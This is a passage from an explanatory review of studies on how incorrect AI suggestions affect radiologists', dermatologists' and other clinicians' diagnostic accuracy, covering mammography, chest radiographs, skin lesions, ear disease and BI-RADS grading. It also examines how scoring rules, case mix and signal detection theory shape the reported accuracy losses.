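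A firmer answer would need more healthy mammograms without marks. The test set had only six, which Taib and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, according to Hall. They also note that they tested one company's software and that their readers had little experience working with AI.

AuntMinnie reports that the researchers advise companies to set their software to minimise missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false alarms. That advice depends on readers elsewhere being equally sceptical, but an earlier experiment with chest radiographs suggests that many are not.

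### Chest radiographs with planted errors

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists whether each of 90 chest radiographs called for a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the set four times, at least a month apart, first alone and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The AI results actually came from one of the researchers, who had labeled every image "normal" or "abnormal" and deliberately included 4 misses and 8 false alarms. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists from the analysis, partly because that radiologist had not fully believed the cover story.

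The three AI sessions differed in how the researchers presented the results. In one, they told radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said it would be deleted. In the third, they said it would stay in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "abnormal".

| Error rate on wrong-AI cases | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
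|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 planted misses) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary follow-up (8 planted false alarms) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of error rose in every AI session, although the rise in unnecessary follow-up with the box narrowly missed statistical significance. With the result kept and no box, sensitivity fell by 30 points and specificity by 35. The screening readers' specificity, by contrast, improved on false alarms. Earlier research is closer to the chest radiograph result. *The message matters*, a paper about prompts from older computer-aided detection software, summarises experiments that found more missed cancers when a prompt failed and more false alarms when it was wrong. False AI findings also lowered the specificity of inexperienced readers in the brain aneurysm experiment.

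The studies compare differently when the changes are expressed as threshold shifts. The shift is the difference between two accuracies after each is converted to its position on the standard normal curve. The table includes an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues describe. In that experiment, separate groups of readers worked with and without computer-aided detection.

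| Experiment | AI error | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI | Change in points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi, mammograms | Miss | 46% | 21% | −25 | 0.7 towards "no" |
| Taib, mammograms | Miss | 71% | 39% | −32 | 0.8 towards "no" |
| Bernstein, result kept, no box | Miss | 97.3% | 67.0% | −30 | 1.5 towards "no" |
| Taib, mammograms | False alarm | 21% | 39% | +18 | 0.5 towards "no" |
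| Bernstein, result kept, no box | False alarm | 48.6% | 14.0% | −35 | 1.0 towards "yes" |

The screening readers and the chest radiologists lost almost the same number of points on missed cancers, but the chest radiologists' shift was nearly twice as large because they started at 97%, where losing 30 points takes a big shift. In the chest study, false alarms lowered accuracy by more points than misses did, but misses caused the larger shift.

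These conversions assume that the AI changed only the threshold, and they are sensitive to small numbers. Five radiologists read four cancers, for a total of 20 readings, so the 2.7% is a model estimate, with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 16%. If the true rate of missed cancers without AI were 16%, the shift would be about 0.55, smaller than the screening readers' shift.

Signal detection theory also offers a way to estimate how large a shift would have been sensible. In the chest study, the "normal" label appeared on 37 healthy patients and 4 with cancer, and the "abnormal" label on 41 patients with cancer and 8 without. A reader makes the best use of a label by moving the threshold by the logarithm of the ratio between its two counts, divided by d′. The radiologists' unaided error rates on the 12 wrong-AI cases imply a d′ of about 1.9, so the best shifts would be 1.2 towards "no" for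 a "normal" label and 0.9 towards "yes" for an "abnormal" one. Across the three AI sessions, the actual shifts were 1.1 to 1.5 and 0.8 to 1.0, respectively.

The match is rough, because 12 cases are too few to estimate d′ well and the calculation assumes that the label and the radiologist err independently. The radiologists also did not know how often the labels were wrong, only that the AI's area under the curve, a measure of how well a system separates diseased from healthy cases, was above 0.85. Even so, much of their accuracy loss on the wrong-AI cases could result from sensibly using labels that were right on 78 of 90 images.

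The screening readers had less reason to shift at all. In their test set, 26 of the 40 marked mammograms (65%) and 14 of the 20 unmarked ones (70%) showed cancer, because the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The scores attached to the marks may have been more informative, but a reader who treated an unmarked image as reassuring, as might be reasonable in a clinic, was bound to do badly.

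The threshold also depends on what readers expect to happen if they are wrong. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up for 86.0% of the false alarms when the AI's result would stay on file and 80.5% when it would not, a statistically significant difference. They may have worried about disagreeing with the AI on the record. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding from the AI for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Many readers in that experiment also assumed the software had been tuned to catch nearly everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. These attitudes would lower the threshold on marked images and raise it on unmarked ones.

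### Studies that combine the two errors

Other yes-or-no experiments report a single figure for all of the AI's errors. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for fractures in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received 3 examinations at random from a pool of 21, 9 of which the AI got wrong. Participants first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its yes-or-no answer with a confidence percentage.

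On examinations the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% before any AI output to 58.8% after the heatmap and 57.5% after the AI's answer, a loss of 4.8 points. Students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. The overall loss may combine a larger loss on missed fractures with a gain on false alarms, or similar losses on both.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the unaided figure counts one judgement per image, while the final figure counts one per examination, which contains several images. A fracture may be visible from only some angles, so some of the difference between the two figures may come from seeing all the images together. If seeing them together helped participants, the true loss would be larger than 4.8 points.

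Rainey and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI's answer had changed their minds. Students said yes 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%. These figures cover both correct and incorrect AI answers, so they are not switch rates.

A study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, does allow a switch rate to be calculated. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, report on 22 endoscopists who judged videos with and without AI. There were 154 judgements on which the AI was wrong:

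| Without AI | With AI | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 79 |

The endoscopists were right on 70 of the 154 cases without AI and 55 with it, an accuracy loss of 10 points. They abandoned 20 of their 70 correct answers, a switch rate of 29%. The following rate was 64%, but in 84 cases (55%) they had given the same wrong answer as the AI before it could have influenced them.

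Roser and colleagues say that overreliance on the AI affected missed disease and false alarms equally, but the counts above combine the two. The 10-point loss therefore has the same uncertainty as the 4.8-point loss in the fracture study, and is hard to compare with the 32 points that screening readers lost on missed cancers alone.

### The share of diseased cases

The share of diseased cases also affects overall accuracy when no AI is involved. A reader who called every case normal would be right on 33% of the 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' study and 50% of the chest radiographs, because those are the shares of healthy patients. In the fracture study, 12 of the 21 examinations were normal, so calling every one normal would give 57.1% accuracy, higher than the participants' 52.2% without AI.

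In ordinary screening, a reader who never recalls anyone is very hard to beat on accuracy. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women in which standard double reading without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. If 0.4% of the women have cancer, its accuracy would be 98.4%, while calling every woman normal would score 99.6% and find no cancers. The 0.4% comes from a different population, but any plausible figure for screening would give a similar result.

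Readers also respond to how common disease is. Wolfe says that they miss more of it as it becomes rarer, which is what a rising threshold would cause. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, and radiologists reading without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening assessments of the same examinations. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%, the same pattern as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. However, these figures cover all cases, not only those on which the AI was wrong.

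Readers in a test full of cancers may therefore start from a different threshold than they use at work, and the same influence from the AI would lower their detection rate by a different number of points. A reader who finds 98% of the cancers in a test would lose 4 points from a shift of 0.5. If that reader finds only 74% at the stricter threshold used in the clinic, the same shift would lower the rate by 18 points.

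## Skin-lesion classification with many categories

A dermatologist choosing among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion has six possible wrong answers. When the AI is wrong, the dermatologist's accuracy loss depends partly on which wrong diagnosis it suggests and partly on whether the researchers treat all six as equally wrong.

### Seven categories and balanced accuracy

Many experiments in this format draw on the same images. HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic images, which are close-up photographs taken through a magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. It became the training set for ISIC 2018, a contest for diagnostic software run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which used a separate test set of 1,511 images. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin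 Lesions* that more than 95% of pigmented lesions in clinical practice fit one of the seven categories.

In a test of PanDerm, an AI model for skin images, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians ISIC 2018 test images in batches of 10 (*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*). The last column of the table below gives the mix of cases.

| Category | Group | Images per batch of 10 |
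|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Malignant | 2 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Malignant | 1 |
| Actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma (sun damage and very early cancer) | Malignant | 1 |
| Nevus (common mole) | Benign | 3 |
| Benign keratosis | Benign | 1 |
| Dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule) | Benign | 1 |
| Vascular lesion | Benign | 1 |

Guessing evenly among the seven categories scores 14.3% on average, but a reader who answers "nevus" every time scores 30%. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the hit rates of the seven categories, where a category's hit rate is the share of its lesions that the reader names correctly. The reader who always answers "nevus" has a hit rate of 100% on nevi and 0% on the other six categories, which averages to 14.3%.

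The advantage can be much larger than in the PanDerm study. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020) used 1,412 images from the same test set, and 809 were nevi, so answering "nevus" for every image would have scored 57%. The study avoided this problem by showing batches of 28 images with four from each category, which makes accuracy and balanced accuracy equal.

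The accuracy loss also depends on the measure used. Suppose wrong AI output lowers a reader's hit rate on melanomas by 35 points and affects nothing else. With the PanDerm mix, accuracy falls by 7 points and balanced accuracy by 5. If the 35-point drop is on dermatofibromas instead, accuracy falls by 3.5 points and balanced accuracy still falls by 5. Balanced accuracy makes tests with different mixes easier to compare, but it gives a category with two images as much weight as one with fifty. Wrong-AI cases often include such small categories because AI mistakes are rarely spread evenly across categories.

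### Probabilities altered to mislead

Tschandl and colleagues ran an early large test of misleading AI on the seven-category task. They first recruited 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each rater diagnosed an image alone, then saw a neural network's output and could change the answer. When the output listed probabilities for all seven categories, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

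They then tested 155 raters with output that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Each test had one image of every diagnosis with the network's real probabilities, two images with altered probabilities and eight images from a telemedicine project. Where the network had favoured the correct diagnosis, the researchers switched the probabilities to favour a random incorrect one. The raters' median change was a gain of 9.5 percentage points with the real probabilities and a loss of 6.3 points with the altered ones.

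The 6.3 points are an accuracy loss in the strict sense, whereas the accuracy gap between right and wrong AI output would have been about 16 points. Raters gave their second answer immediately after their first, so they had little chance to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. But people who have just made a diagnosis may be more reluctant to change it than people who see the AI's answer from the start.

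If these raters were about as accurate alone as those in the first experiment, they lost roughly a tenth of their correct answers, which is small compared with the losses in the mammography and chest radiograph studies. The loss is close to the 5.7 points that the guessing model predicts for seven options, but raters would have lost about as much if they had given up a tenth of the answers they knew and none of their guesses.

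Tschandl and colleagues conclude that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. They chart the change for each of five experience groups but don't give the numbers. Only 14 raters had used dermatoscopy for more than ten years, compared with 63 who had used it for less than a year, so the estimate for the most experienced group is imprecise.

The first experiment has more detail on raters' experience, although its AI was mostly right. The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing AI support, and the experts changed 14.7%. When experts disagreed with the network's top choice, they accepted it in 29.8% of cases if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly a rater answered. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were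 confident, which suggests that wrong advice would sway them more than experts. But they also start with fewer correct answers, so their accuracy would not necessarily fall more.

In the first experiment, the researchers discarded tests with fewer correct answers than chance would give (fewer than four in a batch of 28) to exclude people who were clicking at random. Applying this rule to aided answers in a study of wrong AI output would be risky, because it would remove the people whom the AI had misled most.

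### What overall accuracy leaves open

In the PanDerm study, the accuracy of 41 readers rose from 69% unaided to 80% with the AI's probabilities. Readers with low experience gained 17 points, those with medium experience 12 and those with high experience 6. Yan and colleagues report results by experience and by diagnosis but do not separate out the cases PanDerm got wrong.

The overall figures reveal very little about those cases. PanDerm alone was 81% accurate, so it was wrong on about 19% of readings. Very different results on those readings would all give an overall accuracy of 80%:

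| Accuracy with AI where PanDerm was wrong | Accuracy with AI where PanDerm was right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 87.0% |

In the first row, readers follow the AI in almost every case, including every case it gets wrong. In the last row, they catch half of its mistakes but also reject a fair amount of correct advice. Yan and colleagues suggest that clinicians using PanDerm did no better than PanDerm alone because they followed its advice selectively rather than blindly. The figures fit near-total deference just as well.

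### Plausible and implausible wrong labels

In the test with altered probabilities, the wrong diagnosis was chosen at random. A melanoma might be labeled a nevus, which can look very similar, or a vascular lesion, which usually looks different. A randomly chosen wrong label is the closest look-alike only one time in six.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of wrong label could matter. Suppose raters are 64% accurate alone. When the AI suggests the closest look-alike, they give up 40% of the answers they would have got right, and when it suggests any of the other five wrong diagnoses, they give up 5%. If the AI always suggests the look-alike, accuracy falls by about 26 points. If it picks a wrong label at random, raters give up an average of 10.8% of their correct answers, and accuracy falls by about 7 points. The raters respond to each label the same way in both cases, so the difference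 comes only from which labels the AI suggests. Tschandl and colleagues did not vary the plausibility of the label, so their experiment cannot show how large the real difference is, but the 6.3-point drop they found may understate the harm from realistic mistakes.

A study with only two diagnoses provides a rough contrast, because the wrong label is always the look-alike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, 12 dermatologists classified images as melanoma or nevus, first alone and then with a neural network's answer. When the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the dermatologist switched in 39% of cases (confidence interval 23% to 56%). That is about four times the rate in the seven-category experiment, where raters appear to have lost a tenth of their correct answers. Other differences could contribute, including that the AI's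 errors in the two-diagnosis study were natural and all its participants were board-certified.

The way the AI presents its answer also matters, because a list of probabilities can show the correct diagnosis in second place, while a single label would omit it. In the first experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, raters who changed their diagnosis almost always moved to the network's top choice. Raters who disagreed with the top choice typically kept their own diagnosis only when the network ranked it second or third. Raters also changed more often when the network gave its top choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis.

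Suppose a network rates a melanoma as 85% melanoma, 10% nevus and 2% vascular lesion. If researchers plant an error by swapping the first and last values, the display shows 85% vascular lesion and 2% melanoma, so a rater who correctly says melanoma sees almost no support for it. A natural error might look more like 55% nevus and 40% melanoma, which has a more tempting top label but still gives the correct answer a high probability. Random planted errors are therefore less plausible than natural ones, which reduces the accuracy loss, but they can make the correct answer look less likely, which increases the loss.

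### Images that networks and dermatologists both misread

Natural AI errors cluster on particular lesions. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of neural network on the ISIC 2019 images, which have eight categories because squamous cell carcinoma is counted separately. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If each had made the same number of errors at random, they would have had between 0 and 3 misclassified images in common.

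Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the shared failures and 80 images that every network had classified correctly. They saw no AI output. Their majority diagnosis was right on 29.6% of the shared failures and 66.2% of the other images.

The difference is 37 points, although no AI had influenced anyone. Researchers who only compare aided accuracy on right and wrong output, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammography experiment, could mistake a difference like this for the effect of bad advice. Cino and colleagues make the same point about an earlier study in which physicians did worse on images that AI had misclassified. Their own selection is extreme, though, because it compares images that all five networks misclassified with images that all five got right. The gap for a single network's errors would probably be smaller.

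Balanced accuracy, the average of the eight hit rates, is 65.9% on the easy images and 22.8% on the difficult ones. This 43-point gap is wider than the gap in plain accuracy because melanomas were the most common of the difficult images and among the easiest of them for the dermatologists, and balanced accuracy gives them less weight.

The mistakes cluster heavily on certain pairs of diagnoses:

| True diagnosis (difficult images) | Images | Correct majority diagnosis | Most common mistake |
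|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 58 | 31 | Nevus (18) |
| Nevus | 26 | 7 | Melanoma (13) |
| Benign keratosis | 22 | 1 | Melanoma (10) |
| Actinic keratosis | 16 | 2 | Melanoma (7) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 14 | 0 | Actinic keratosis (6) |

The dermatologists misclassified 27 of the 58 melanomas, 18 of them as nevi. If the errors had been spread evenly over the seven wrong labels, about 4 would have been labeled nevi. If a network had called all 58 melanomas nevi, the dermatologists would have matched its wrong answer on 31% of them without seeing it.

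Cino and colleagues name image quality as a main cause of the shared failures, and the dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. However, the 29.6% already excludes the difficult images they flagged, so poor images cannot be the whole explanation. Incorrect reference labels are also unlikely to explain the failures, because 245 of the 254 shared failures from HAM10000 were diagnosed from tissue under the microscope.

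### Benign or malignant instead of seven categories

Researchers can also collapse the seven categories into two, benign and malignant, and score only whether the reader chose the right group. In an example from Rinner and colleagues, answering "basal cell carcinoma" for a melanoma counts as correct under this rule. In their study, readers without expert experience named the exact category 58.6% of the time. When scored on the two groups, they had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 77.4%, so their accuracy was between those figures.

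Collapsing diagnoses into benign and malignant can hide an accuracy loss. Suppose a reader diagnoses 20 melanomas alone, then again with AI output that is wrong on all of them. In one version of the test, the AI labels every lesion "basal cell carcinoma", and in the other it labels every lesion "nevus". In both, the reader changes 6 correct answers to the AI's label. After collapsing, those 6 answers count as errors only in the nevus version, because basal cell carcinoma is malignant, like melanoma.

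| Test | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Nevus | Correct, seven categories | Correct, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 80% |
| AI says "basal cell carcinoma" | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| AI says "nevus" | 8 | 2 | 10 | 40% | 50% |

With seven categories, either wrong label lowers accuracy by 30 points. With two groups, "nevus" still lowers it by 30 points, but "basal cell carcinoma" doesn't lower it, because that label is correct under two-group scoring. The 20 images with that label would therefore not be wrong-AI cases. The label could even raise two-group accuracy if it led the reader to change a "nevus" to a "basal cell carcinoma".

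Many randomly chosen wrong labels would also stay in the correct group, so they would not count as errors under two-group scoring. Two of the six possible wrong labels for a malignant category are malignant, and three of the six for a benign category are benign. If researchers altered the output for equal numbers of images from each category, about 43% of the wrong labels would stay in the correct group.

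Output that gives only a probability of malignancy can also mislead raters even when it counts as correct. Tschandl and colleagues found that raters who saw such output switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at an average cutoff below 25%. If researchers score the AI with a 50% cutoff, a 30% chance of malignancy for a benign mole counts as correct, yet many raters would treat it as a warning.

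Published studies use both two-category and multi-category formats. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* found that 8 of 31 dermoscopy studies used multiple categories and another 5 developed software for both. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of clinicians working with AI, also includes a mix of formats.

### A three-category example from ear disease

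A study of ear disease provides data for calculating the accuracy loss from natural AI errors when the AI shows a category without probabilities. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear, nose and throat doctors classified 100 eardrum images as chronic otitis media (visible as a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. They read the images first without the AI and then, three months later, with its answer.

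Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7% among professors and from 54.4% to 86.6% among junior residents. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 100 images, which gives 65 readings with wrong output. In those readings, 13 correct first answers became wrong and 5 wrong ones became right, a net loss of 8 readings, or 12 percentage points. The published counts imply that 41 to 46 of the 65 first answers were correct, so the doctors abandoned 28% to 32% of their correct answers. The rate of switching to the AI's answer cannot be higher than that, and may be slightly lower if some doctors moved to the remaining wrong category. Because the AI was wrong on only five images, one unusually misleading eardrum image could account for much of the loss.

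These five images do not seem to have been especially hard for people, unlike the skin images in Cino and colleagues' study. The doctors' first answers were right on 63% to 71% of these readings, compared with 64% over all 100 images. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists agreed, which may have removed the most ambiguous ones.

Changes unrelated to wrong advice were also common. Across all 100 images, 46 correct first answers became wrong in the second reading, but in 33 of these cases the doctor had initially agreed with the AI. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 to ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. Wrong advice could have caused only the other 13, so attributing all 46 to the AI would have overstated its possible effect by a factor of three and a half.

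## Ordered scales: BI-RADS and Gleason grading

Unlike the seven skin-lesion diagnoses, the categories of an ordered scale form a sequence, so every error has a size and a direction. A radiologist who rates a breast 4 when the correct category is 3 is one category too high, while one who rates it 1 when the correct category is 5 is four categories too low. The accuracy loss from wrong AI output therefore depends on how far the AI's suggestion is from the correct category and on whether the researchers give credit for near misses.

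### Which steps change treatment

BI-RADS has five categories for a finished assessment of a mammogram:

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Close to 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Close to 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Repeat imaging, usually after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
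| 5 | Highly suspicious | 95% or more | Biopsy |

BI-RADS also has a category 0, for an incomplete assessment, and a category 6, for a cancer that a biopsy has already proven. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, left both out of their experiment because neither made sense for a single reading of images. They also treated categories 1 and 2 as clinically interchangeable. Moving from category 1 to 2 changes nothing for the patient, whereas moving from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a wait of some months. Categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy.

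Gleason grading also ends in five ordered groups. Pathologists grade the patterns of glands in a prostate tumour from 3 (glands still well formed) to 5 (hardly any glands left), then add two grades, writing the most common pattern's grade first. Grade group 1 is 3 + 3, group 2 is 3 + 4, group 3 is 4 + 3, group 4 is any total of 8, and group 5 is a total of 9 or 10. Groups 2 and 3 both total 7, but in group 3 the more aggressive pattern makes up most of the tumour.

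Patients in grade group 1 can often choose active surveillance (regular checks instead of surgery or radiotherapy). *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a 2026 review, notes that pathologists find it hard to tell pattern 3 from pattern 4, a distinction that can decide whether a patient is eligible for surveillance. Many changes of grade matter less. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a study at three specialist centres in England, pathologists changed the diagnosis or grade group of 21 of 386 patients after an AI second read, and only 5 of those changes could have affected treatment.

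### One set of answers scored four ways

Exact match is the strictest scoring rule, because only the correct category counts. Within-one scoring also accepts a neighbouring category. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure for ordered scales, gives each error a penalty that grows with the square of its size. With five categories, the penalty for an error of d steps is d²/16, so an error of one step carries 1/16 of the maximum penalty, two steps carry 4/16 and four steps carry the full penalty. The score is

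weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance),

where the chance figure, like chance agreement, comes from shuffling the reader's answers at random. Ordinary kappa gives every wrong category the same penalty.

Suppose a radiologist reads 20 mammograms, four from each BI-RADS category, and gets all of them right without AI. The radiologist then rereads them with an AI that is wrong on every one, and follows the AI's answer on 8. The table shows the second reading's score under each rule and how often the radiologist is on the correct side of the threshold for biopsy, which lies between categories 3 and 4.

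| Answers with wrong AI | Exact match | Within one | Weighted kappa | Correct side of the biopsy line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moved one step, spread over the scale | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 8 moved one step, all between 3 and 4 | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 60% |
| 8 moved two steps, spread over the scale | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 70% |

In the top row, the average observed penalty is (8 × 1/16) / 20 = 0.025. The penalty expected by chance is 0.25, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.025/0.25 = 0.90.

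Exact accuracy falls by 40 points in all three rows, the same as the following rate, because all 20 answers were right to begin with. Within-one accuracy does not fall when the advice is one step off. It could even rise if some readers started two steps off, because those who copied the AI would then get credit. If a study also applied the within-one rule to the AI, the first two rows would contain no wrong-AI cases.

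Weighted kappa falls somewhat, and by the same amount, in the first two rows, although the radiologist makes four times as many wrong biopsy decisions in the second. It also ignores whether a wrong answer is too high or too low. If the radiologist had moved 8 answers up by one step, two from each of the categories 1 to 4, the score would again be 0.90. Some of those patients would have had an unnecessary biopsy, but none would have missed a necessary one.

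The choice of cases also affects weighted kappa. If the 20 mammograms were ten 3s and ten 4s, and the radiologist followed the AI in rating four of the 3s as 4 and four of the 4s as 3, exact accuracy would still be 60%, but weighted kappa would be 0.20. Weighted kappa compares the observed errors with those expected by chance. In this set, even random answers would be at most one step off, so one-step errors lower kappa more than they would in a set with a wider range of categories.

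Real readings show how much the choice of rule can matter. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), 10 radiology residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their original ratings alongside the output of an AI system, which reported one of four levels of suspicion, and could revise their ratings. Two expert radiologists had agreed on the correct categories.

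| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the experts | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Within one category | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Average distance from the experts' category | 0.67 steps | 0.64 steps |
| Share of the experts' 4s and 5s that residents also rated 4 or 5 | 72.0% | 82.3% |

Across 2,230 pairs of readings, the AI seems to have made almost no difference to how often ratings exactly matched the experts' category, but a fairly large difference at the biopsy threshold. The researchers used a working AI system and planted no errors, so the table has no figure for accuracy loss from wrong AI output, though 80 ratings moved further from the experts' category and 131 moved closer.

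The residents' readings also show that exact match counts many errors that would not matter to a patient. Without AI, they disagreed with the experts on 53.4% of ratings. They were on the wrong side of the line between 2 and 3 in 21.4% of ratings and of the line between 3 and 4 in 9.1%. At least 43% of their disagreements were therefore between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5.

### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions

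Dratsch and colleagues scored ratings by exact match. Before the test, each radiologist read 10 training mammograms on which every suggestion from the supposed AI was correct, which presumably encouraged trust in it. In the test, more experienced radiologists had a smaller gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Gap |
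|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, which also reports that the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at a median of 2.

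All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Radiologists with 5 months' experience would be unlikely to match colleagues with more than 10 years' if they were all reading alone, so correct suggestions probably helped the inexperienced group a good deal. That group's larger accuracy gap between correct and wrong suggestions would then reflect more help from the correct ones as well as more harm from the wrong ones.

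Residents in the Romanian study by Cîrlig and colleagues, who had 3 to 12 months' experience, matched the experts' category 46.6% of the time without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about the same alone, the 60-point gap would consist of roughly a 33-point gain from right suggestions and a 27-point loss from wrong ones. This split could easily be wrong by 10 points or more, because the two studies used different images and different standards for the correct category. However, wrong suggestions could hardly account for the whole gap, because these beginners would then have had to be about 80% accurate alone.

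Dratsch and colleagues also measured what they call the degree of bias. When the AI suggested too high a category, this averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The measure is almost certainly a total or a count over several mammograms. It cannot be the average shift per mammogram, because the largest possible upward shift on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 steps, and with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.8, some inexperienced radiologists must have scored more than 4. The results therefore show that beginners followed inflated suggestions more than experts did, but not how many steps they moved on a typical case.

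Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues set the size and direction of each wrong suggestion in advance. Their 92 radiologists each rated both breasts in 15 mammograms. The supposed AI was wrong on 8 of the 30 breasts, by one category on six and by two categories on the other two. Four of the wrong suggestions were too high and four were too low. The researchers kept most of the errors small because larger ones might have led radiologists to distrust the AI and ignore it.

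Radiologists chose the exact category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, a gap of 50 points. Again, there is no unaided accuracy to compare this with. Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion and did so for 84% of mammograms, so the effect of seeing it may be somewhat larger.

The radiologists' errors were mostly in the AI's direction, which is more informative than the gap. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of ratings were too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. Suggestions that were too low and too high were equally common, so about 65% of ratings on the wrong-AI cases erred in the AI's direction, 28% were correct and only about 6% erred in the opposite direction. If the wrong suggestions had merely confused the radiologists, their errors would have been spread more evenly between the two directions. The average error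 was also largest for the two suggestions that were off by two categories.

Four breasts in each direction are too few to tell whether suggestions that are too low are more persuasive, as they may seem to be. Radiologists largely ignored the suggestion on one of the four breasts where it was too high. The correct category's position on the scale also matters. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues left out cases whose correct category was 1, so a correct rating was always between 2 and 5. A radiologist cannot overrate a 5, and can underrate a 2 only by calling it a 1, a difference with no clinical meaning. Even with correct suggestions, radiologists often rated too high, and the correct category was 2 in 87% of those overratings.

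An AI error of two steps can also influence a radiologist partially. If the correct category is 2 and the AI suggests 4, the radiologist may settle on 3. Exact-match scoring marks this answer wrong, and the following rate excludes it because it differs from the AI's. With an error of one step, there is no category in between, so the radiologist can only choose the correct category, the AI's, or an unrelated wrong one.

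### Suggestions moved by one category

In a third mammography experiment, researchers secretly moved 30% of a real AI system's suggestions by only one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the study, which Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led and published in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, with at least a month between sessions.

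When the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed the altered suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave a rating first and saw the suggestion afterwards, they wrongly revised a correct rating in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

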